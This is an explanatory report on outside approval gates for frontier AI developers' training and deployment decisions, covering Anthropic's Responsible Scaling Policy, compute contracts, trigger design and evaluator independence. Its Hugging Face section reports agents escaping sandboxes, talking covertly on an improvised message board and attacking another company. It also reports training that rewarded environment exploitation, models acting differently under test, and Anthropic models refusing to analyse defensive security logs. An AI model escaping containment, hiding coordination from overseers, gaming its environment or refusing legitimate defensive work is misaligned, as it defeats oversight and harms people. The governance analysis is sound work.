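# Outside approval of AI developers' deployment decisions and staff incentives

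## What an approval gate is and why developers' own promises may not be enough

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Their managers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready, who may use it and what tests it must pass first. An approval gate is a rule that limits this discretion by barring a developer from taking a defined step until a named party outside its management consents.

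Suppose a developer finishes testing a new model on the first of the month, and its chief executive wants to start selling access on the fifteenth. Under the company's charter, nobody may release a model this capable until an outside safety council agrees in writing. Management sends the council the test results and releases the model if the council consents. If the council refuses, management can fix the model and ask again, or shelve it. The council is the approver, and the release is the gated decision. The charter also needs a default rule, which settles what happens if the council has not answered by the deadline.

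Other industries have had approval gates for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may go on sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 AI-based devices with FDA authorisation by early 2025. It rates the FDA's accountability regime as strong, partly because the agency can also issue recalls and withdraw authorisations. Frontier models mostly face no comparable gate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

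### What each right allows on the day of a release

Developers often describe outside oversight without distinguishing between the different powers an outsider could have. The differences become clear when management wants to release a model and the outsider objects.

| Right | What the holder can do that day | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | Withhold consent, so that the release cannot take effect | The release waits |
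| Veto | Say no before the deadline, which stops the release | The release goes ahead |
| Appointment right | Choose or remove directors, who may then overrule management | The release goes ahead |
| Audit right | Inspect tests and records, and report on them | The release goes ahead |
| Right to be consulted | Give advice, which management must hear and may reject | The release goes ahead |
| Right to publish | Tell the public what is wrong | The release goes ahead |

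An approval right and a veto can both stop a release, but they differ in whom delay hurts. An approver who lacks information can hold the release until it arrives, whereas a veto holder who lacks information must either object without it or let the deadline pass. A rule that treats silence as consent therefore turns an approval right into a veto, even if the document still calls it an approval right.

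An appointment right may be more useful than either over several years, since whoever picks the directors shapes every later decision. It works poorly on the day of a decision, because new directors need time to take their seats and may then side with management.

Audits and publication influence a developer through how other people react to them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence in its conclusions and that Anthropic redacted a lot of the report before publication. The report gave the public useful evidence it would not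 otherwise have had, but it left the decision about pace with Anthropic.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* and argue that review without power can do harm. They say that institutions involved in the military use of AI research document their "due consideration" of a risk, then treat the paperwork as if it had discharged their responsibility. They do not measure how often this happens, but their argument is a reason to ask of any review what an objection from the reviewer would have changed.

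### Company-law terms

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and makes or approves the largest decisions, while the executives run the business from day to day. Shareholders elect the directors, but they need not all have equal say. A company can issue more than one class of shares, each with its own rights. One class might carry ten votes a share, the right to elect two directors, or the right to consent before the company takes specified actions. These rights are set out in the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state, so an approval gate could be created through a special share class.

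Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the benefit of the company and its shareholders and put their interests ahead of the directors' own. They must also inform themselves properly before deciding. A director who blocks a profitable release, or lets an outsider block it, must be able to reconcile that decision with this duty.

A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, gives its directors more discretion. They must balance that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects against shareholders' financial return. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. But the directors do the balancing, and this legal form alone gives nobody outside the company a say over a release.

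Unvested equity is stock that a company has promised an employee, who keeps it only after staying for a set period or after an agreed event. It is one kind of staff incentive, which here means pay, bonuses, shares and vesting terms that make staff gain from a particular decision. A researcher whose shares vest next spring has a personal reason to want a successful launch this winter.

### How a promise of restraint loses its hold

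Developers can promise to hold back without an approval gate, and many have, but their incentive to keep the promise weakens as the dangerous capability gets closer, a problem economists call time inconsistency. When a developer makes the promise, the capability is years away, so a pledge to stop on reaching it requires almost no sacrifice and earns goodwill from recruits, customers and legislators. Once the capability is close, keeping the pledge means giving up revenue, and perhaps a place at the frontier, while rivals carry on. The managers who would bear these losses also judge whether the capability has been reached, and they usually have a large say in rewriting the pledge. Even if they meant the pledge sincerely, they may find reasons to change it, some of them good.

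Competition makes promises of restraint harder to keep. Sahoo and colleagues use a toy model in which an institution picks a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1 while its rivals' average is *r̄*. Its payoff is β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*², where β is the advantage from pressing on while others hold back, γ the reputational reward for restraint and κ the penalty for restraint. The best choice is (γ − β*r̄*)/2κ, and if every institution reasons this way, restraint settles at γ/(2κ + β). With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), that is 0.15. These values are placeholders, so the number has no empirical weight. The important result is that the more others hold back, the more one institution gains by defecting. A binding veto solves this in the model only because the model assumes that everyone obeys it.

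### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The best-documented real case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. Its original if-then rules required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place if a model passed a given capability level. The October 2024 entry in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still refers to a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

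Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, and this promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make a strong safety case, and it needs time to match them.

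The old pledge always had an exception in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. Anthropic widened it in the second version to let itself lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

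Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were far less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for any company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

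Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes more frankly about the incentives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the matching requirements in that time without something like a pause, potentially for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models fell short of the thresholds. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also argues that rigid promises can commit a company to actions that turn out to be bad for safety. To the objection that a promise is worthless if the company can revise it at any time, he answers that this revision took about a year of hard work.

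Critics reply that the pledge did some good even if Anthropic would never have kept it in full. Williams and Freund think that breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulators, so dropping it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new transparency measures, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. On balance they came to support the change, because they prefer candour to a promise that the company would not honour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a harsher view from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who lists the new policy among the signs that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or favour,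 including a delay to its Mythos model. These losses look real and are evidence about Anthropic's character, but they do not oblige the company to decide the same way next time.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported meeting the threshold that worried Karnofsky, according to an amendment to its stock-market prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter piece that credits a bot as co-author. The threshold is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the amendment, dated 10 November, Anthropic based its finding on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. Nobody can say for certain whether the old pledge would have forced a pause, because Anthropic had judged its newest released model to be below the threshold a day before the amendment, and the escape clause might have applied anyway.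 Anthropic had withdrawn the pledge less than nine months before it reported meeting the threshold.

A developer can, however, restrain itself without an outside approver. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in a field where a few months separate the leading American companies. But a developer can also end its restraint whenever it likes, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the voluntary measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time".

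An approval gate would solve part of this problem. It gives the decision to someone who does not lose revenue by refusing, and if it is drafted well, management cannot change its rules alone. It also partly addresses Karnofsky's objection to rigid rules, because an approver can approve a model after looking at it and the current evidence. But a gate does not remove the pressure to keep up with competitors. Unless rivals face a similar gate, as makers of medical devices do, a refusal lets them get ahead just as a voluntary pause would.

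### Three questions for any gate

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a right to choose directors. The board and the trust must both approve the company's Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

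In that exceptional case, their approval applies to the report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. A gate has to block a specified step. This could be external deployment, which makes a model available to people outside the developer, or internal deployment, where the company uses the model itself, including for its own research. If a gate covers only external deployment, the company can still use an unapproved model to build the next one.

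Management could still ignore the refusal. The RSP provides for staff complaints, a yearly outside check on procedure and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers who publish their views, but none of these stops a release. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, whose consent it does not need. Later amendments have both tightened and loosened the policy. Anthropic's online version log (2026) shows that the trust gained the power in April to approve the choice of outside reviewers. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was the fourth revision since February. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat publication as a first step, which a laboratory can take alone. They rank a contract that lets an outsider stop a release above it, and a law above that. They would also ask for proof that someone has used the power to stop a release, or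 tested it with independent observers present, and failing that, for a plain admission that nobody has.

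## Choosing which decisions need outside approval

A developer makes many decisions between planning a model and selling it, and an approver who had to consent to all of them would end up running the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions". They want developers to keep a record of the earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Because waiting for approval holds up work and keeping a record doesn't, approval should be required only for a few decisions that are hard to undo, at a point where a refusal would still change the outcome.

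### From the training run to the published weights

The table lists six candidate decisions in the order they usually arise. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Decision | Can the developer undo it? | What an approver could know by then | What delay costs |
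|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Yes, by stopping and deleting the model, though the money is gone | The size and purpose of the run, security plans, results from earlier models | Idle chips and a later start for everything that follows |
| Deploy internally | Partly: staff lose access, but the model's work remains | Test results on the new model | Slower research while rivals continue |
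| Give agents access outside a test environment | The permissions, yes; the agents' actions, often not | Planned permissions, monitoring and behaviour in earlier tests | Little for a single test, more if agents do daily work |
| Limited release | Mostly, because the developer knows who has access | Full test results and experience from internal use | Some revenue and feedback from customers |
| General release | Access, yes; harm already done, no | All of that, plus experience from the limited release | Usually the most revenue per day |
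| Publish the weights | No | All of that, plus experience from the general release | Benefits to outside researchers and security teams |

Before a training run, an approver can judge the developer's plans but has no new model to test. The approver could therefore consent in stages, first permitting the run to start and then having testers examine the partly trained model at fixed points.

A training gate is also useful after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, provides for stopping further development once a model reaches "critical" capability in a field such as cyber operations. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that OpenAI classed its Astra model as critical in cyber without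 having made that update, and that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Before the restart, OpenAI had slowed some training and promised new safeguards. With a training gate, an outsider could have delayed the restart until those safeguards were in the framework.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to deploy their most capable systems internally first, and never to release some of them. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research may gain more by keeping the model from rivals than by selling it. A requirement for outside approval before release would never apply to a model that is only used internally.

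Internal use can also be hard to reverse. Management can quickly withdraw a model from staff, but the code it wrote and the training data it prepared may already be part of its successor. In September, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That reliance also makes delay disruptive, although staff could keep using the previous model while they waited. It would be sensible to require outside approval when a new model is clearly more capable than the last one, and again when use widens from a small test team to all staff, or from helping researchers to running research alone. Stix and colleagues propose similar tiers of access. They also found that rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides already limit internal access and use.

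Agents need a separate approval requirement because they act on other systems. A developer can revoke an agent's permissions immediately, but it may not be able to reverse what the agent did on somebody else's computers. Developers should need outside approval before giving an agent access to systems they do not own. They should also need it before testing an agent's dangerous skills with the usual safeguards switched off, because an agent that escapes from such a test can do the same damage as one that was given access.

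There is a good case for requiring separate approvals for limited and general release. In a draft of its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic warned that unexpected capabilities may not appear until after deployment, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A limited release gives these capabilities time to emerge while the developer can still withdraw the model from everyone who has it. But requiring two approvals can delay a model twice, and Anthropic told investors in the same draft that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

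Publishing the weights should face the strictest approval requirement, since the developer cannot recall the copies and users can train the safeguards out of them. Withholding approval can still hurt people who would use the model for defence. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, two Anthropic models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports. An approver should hear from security teams like Hugging Face's before refusing a release.

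### Contracts that make a later refusal expensive

Outside approval may also come too late because the company has already promised to spend the money it expects the next model to earn. Developers rent most of their computing power under long contracts, and Anthropic has disclosed the size of its contracts.

Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from a 10 November amendment to the company's stock-market prospectus. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October and left the table of contractual obligations blank, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November with a total of $895.4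 billion, and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Press reports at the time of the original filing put the commitments at about $800 billion, including a New York Times tally of $807 billion cited in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That leaves roughly $680 billion on firmer terms. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March 2027. Under its much stricter contract with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. It can cancel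 only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

A short refusal looks affordable. If the payments fell evenly over the year, about $8 billion would come due during a six-week delay like the one Anthropic adopted for training its next model. Anthropic would take in almost as much revenue in those six weeks at its third-quarter pace, and Infobae puts its cash and short-term investments at $132 billion. A refusal that lasted for years would be much harder to survive. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

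Anthropic would have some room to adapt to a refusal. It says that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, so it could use capacity meant for a refused model to run existing models. Amodei has also said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Even so, an approver who believed that a refusal might bankrupt the company would find it hard to refuse, and management would have a strong incentive to raise that risk.

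Outside approval could be required only for computing contracts that exceed a set size and that the developer cannot cancel. Requiring it for every computing contract would be a mistake, because a safety council knows little about buying data centres and a slow answer could lose scarce capacity to a rival. The approver would decide only whether the company could still pay if it had to shelve its next model for, say, a year. Management could meet that test by keeping more cash or by negotiating a right to pause payments or resell capacity. A requirement adopted now would not undo the contracts Anthropic has already signed, so its approver would start under the financial pressure they create.

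### Writing the trigger

A trigger defines when management must ask for outside approval. It can be based on what the model can do, how much computing power went into it, how people use it, or whether something has gone wrong.

A capability threshold follows the danger most closely. A rule might require consent before anyone uses a model that can, in an agreed test, break into a well-defended network without human help. The weakness of such a rule is that the developer usually runs the test, and the result may be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biology. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which Anthropic's draft prospectus described as a "significant limitation" on judging safety. The rule can reduce these problems by having an outsider run the test and by requiring consent when the result is unclear.

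Under a compute threshold, management must seek outside approval for any training run that will use more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer knows the number before training starts, and an auditor can check it against chip records. But the number is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and a developer can improve a finished model with a little more training, or train a small model on a large one's answers. The count should therefore include the computing used for any earlier model that the new one builds on, and the parties should review the threshold every year.

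A change of use means using a model for something other than what the approver cleared it for. Consent would apply to a particular group of users, set of tools and set of safeguards, and management would have to ask again before changing them. Requiring consent for every change would overwhelm the approver, because developers adjust their products constantly, but requiring it only for "material" changes would let management decide what is material. A short list of changes that need consent works better: a new class of users, a tool that can reach the internet, the removal of a safeguard, and unsupervised use in AI research.

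An incident trigger stops an activity after a defined event and requires consent to resume it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. It also gives management a reason to monitor less, or to classify a serious event as minor. The rule should therefore define the event by facts an engineer can observe, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network, and leave judgments of severity for later.

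These triggers fail in different ways, so an approval requirement should use several and take effect as soon as any one of them is met. Management must always be free to shut down a model, withdraw access or fix a security flaw without outside approval.

The easiest way for a company to avoid an approval requirement is to rename the step that triggers it. A company that needs consent for a "release" can instead offer customers a preview, a pilot or a joint evaluation. The rule should therefore define a release as access by anyone who does not work for the developer, whatever the company calls it. It should also state what "deployment" covers, so that the approver does not have to rely on a possible reading of the word. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could cover more than public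 or commercial release in most of them, and that some expressly included internal use.

OpenAI's documents show why the definition matters. Its Preparedness Framework applies to internally deployed models. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, largely covers external deployment, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI risks penalties under California's AI safety law, SB 53, for breaching the Frontier Governance Framework, so its promise about internal use is in the Preparedness Framework, which has weaker legal backing.

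Management can also split one large step into several small ones. It might divide a training run into three, each just below the compute threshold, or add 900 customers a month when the limit for a limited release is 1,000. It might give an agent one new permission a week until the agent can do almost anything. An aggregation clause deals with this by counting related steps over the previous 12 months as one, including steps by subsidiaries and contractors. The parties will sometimes disagree about which steps are related, so the clause should require work to wait until they settle the question.

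### Testing the list on the Hugging Face incident

From May to July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain them, without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Agents escaped, reached the internet and later broke into Hugging Face. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an unreleased model did most of this, and that the agents first reached the web on 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a further warning from a monitoring tool on 27 June. The table lists these dates with others from OpenAI and Not For Private Gain.

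| Date in 2026 | What happened | Gate that could have applied |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems | None, unless somebody noticed |
| Late May | An internal team sees the board activity and forbidden internet access; testing goes on | Incident trigger |
| 27 June | After the alert, responders link the activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Incident trigger |
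| 4–5 July | Agents crash an internal server; the security team responds | Incident trigger |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | Consent to resume |
| Weekend of 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Too late |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Too late |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Too late |

A rule requiring approval only before release would not have covered any of these decisions, because OpenAI was not asking to release anything. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a less powerful model. An approver who reviewed its commercial version would have learned little about how it would behave in a test without the commercial safeguards. Some reporting laws may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that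 carried out most of the attack.

Requiring outside approval for internal deployment might not have helped either, since OpenAI could have argued that testing a model is different from deploying it. Requiring approval to give agents outside access would also have failed if the requirement covered only permissions, because nobody at OpenAI gave the agents permission to leave. The requirement needed to cover the test itself, and the approval needed to lapse as soon as containment failed.

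An incident trigger based on forbidden internet access would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. One that required a "serious loss of control" probably would not have applied then, because the people who saw the signs did not understand what they meant. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. It is not public whether the safety committee of OpenAI's board knew about the earlier warnings.

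The decision to resume on 7 July is the strongest case for requiring approval of more decisions. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had crashed an internal server, and the attack was still four days away. But an approver might have agreed to resume, because the security team had blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the request would have described those repairs. The approver would also have needed the reports from May and June to see that the repairs were not enough. A rule on resuming work should therefore require management to search for earlier related alerts and include them with its request.

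Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Most of the evidence about those signals comes from OpenAI, because it asked the outside organisations that analysed the incident, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

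Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems from an outside contractor's test environment. Outside approval should therefore cover tests that contractors run as well as those the developer runs itself.

A trigger this sensitive would fire often. An OpenAI employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while", and an approver who had to halt the whole company each time would soon face pressure to approve requests without careful review. The automatic stop should apply only to the affected test and the models in it. The approver could then extend the stop to other tests, or to training, if the evidence pointed to a wider fault. In this case it did, since OpenAI later found that its training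 had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

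## Choosing the approver and keeping it independent

An approver deciding whether a developer may resume testing after an incident must understand what the engineers did and be able to refuse without losing money, access or a job. Few candidates meet both conditions, because the people who know a frontier model best usually work for its developer or want to stay on good terms with the company. Governments can also act as approvers, but a developer can use a contract to give a private body the right to approve or refuse, without waiting for a new law.

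### Eight private candidates

| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains or loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | Whatever the company tells its directors | It has a mission, but often owns a large stake in the company | A refusal can reduce its own wealth |
| Trust | Little at first, though trustees can hire experts | Nothing, if trustees may not hold shares | It relies on management for information |
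| Specialist evaluator | How to test models and read the results | It wants access to the next model | The developer can choose a milder evaluator |
| Investors | The finances, and little about the model | They profit from a release | They may also own part of a rival |
| Employees | The model, its tests and its near misses | Their shares gain value from a successful launch | Management can dismiss them |
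| Commercial partner | How customers use the product | It earns revenue from new models | It loses business by refusing |
| Insurer | Past claims, of which AI has few | It pays for insured harm | It has no reason to care about harm above the policy limit |
| Rival developers | How frontier models work | They gain when a competitor has to wait | Antitrust law, and the temptation to trade favours |

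Employees know the most and, acting together, can overturn a board's decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. A revolt by employees and investors soon forced the board to reinstate him and remove most of its own members, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) recounts. But that is little reason to expect staff to oppose a launch that would make them richer.

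Investors may also hold stakes in a developer's competitors. In October 2024 OpenAI asked the investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back five other companies, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е поискала от инвеститорите си да не финансират конкурентни компании*. The request was not legally binding, and SoftBank and Fidelity had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. A fund with both holdings might gain by blocking an OpenAI release just before xAI launched a competing model, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the fund had blocked it for safety reasons.

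Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company to check its safety work, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, and the conflict of interest would be worse if it could also block a release.

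Insurance has a better history. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). An AI insurer could likewise require inspection as a condition of cover or charge inspected developers less. But an insurer can learn from many small boiler accidents, whereas the worst AI risks are rare and could affect the whole world at once. Koivula and Tlaie accept this difficulty and say strong liability laws would be needed first.

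Rival developers have the technical knowledge that trustees lack, but choosing them would be legally risky. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Google and OpenAI could hold back each other's models, a court might see the arrangement as a way to limit competition. The two could also approve each other's models too easily, each hoping for the same treatment.

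Banking offers a more encouraging precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and suspended or expelled members that failed. Members had reason to be strict because a panic at one bank could spread to the rest. AI developers share some of this interest, since an accident at one laboratory can bring regulation on all of them. Even so, a separate body should make the approval decisions and keep each developer's launch plans from the others.

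The best approver is probably a trust or nonprofit that has no large stake in the company and takes advice from specialist evaluators. Trustees can hire experts to supply the knowledge they lack more easily than an investor or partner can give up its financial interest. Employees are more useful for giving the approver information than for voting on its decisions, provided they can speak to it safely.

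### How a developer could put pressure on its approver

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Their model is NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

If management appoints the approver, it can pick somebody agreeable. If it can also dismiss the approver or decline to renew a contract, even a strict approver has a reason to give way. Fixed terms help if somebody outside management chooses the successor and can remove an approver only for misconduct. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may also still own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or may later take a job at one they assessed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before anyone moved between an assessor and an AI company.

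Enron is the classic warning about pay. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. AI evaluators also have financial ties to the developers they assess. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, though it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

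Koivula and Tlaie would replace such payments with a common fund. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a company. A separate nonprofit would hold the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them between companies. The same rate applied to the $70.7 billion of computing payments that Anthropic owes in the year after September 2026 would raise about $35 million. A common fund stops one developer from punishing an assessor, but a few large contributors could still cut the budget together, so contributors should commit the money several years ahead. Koivula and Tlaie think that independent management would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. Their argument covers shared funding, but a shared power to delay products would need separate legal advice.

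Even a fully independent approver can be wrong if it sees only what management sends. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, which was too late to catch failures like the Hugging Face incident.

Access during an investigation can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An approver's contract should therefore let it demand records, interview staff in private, and refuse consent if the developer does not cooperate.

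Liability for a wrong decision is harder to settle. An approver that could owe shareholders billions for blocking a launch would rarely block one. But an approver that had to pay for any harm from a model it had cleared might refuse nearly everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who protects his record by turning away the sickest patients. A sensible contract would protect the approver when it decides honestly, whether it approves or blocks a launch, and hold it responsible for corruption or for ignoring evidence. The developer should remain liable for harm its model does, or it could use the approval as an excuse.

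### What METR may do inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced the most extensive outside access to a frontier developer reported so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by the broadcaster CNA. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions.

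METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it does not reveal the material.

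Press accounts differ on whether METR may see those categories at all. The first CNA story says they are off limits, while a second version, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them only as grounds for redaction. The difference matters most for model architecture, because METR could miss a risk that depends on a design it has never seen.

METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

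| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval; evaluators may publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights to publish.

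METR's new terms go well beyond its earlier work for Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report. That report relied substantially on private evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

The new terms also followed a dispute about publication. Two people told Reuters, in the story carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' findings as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

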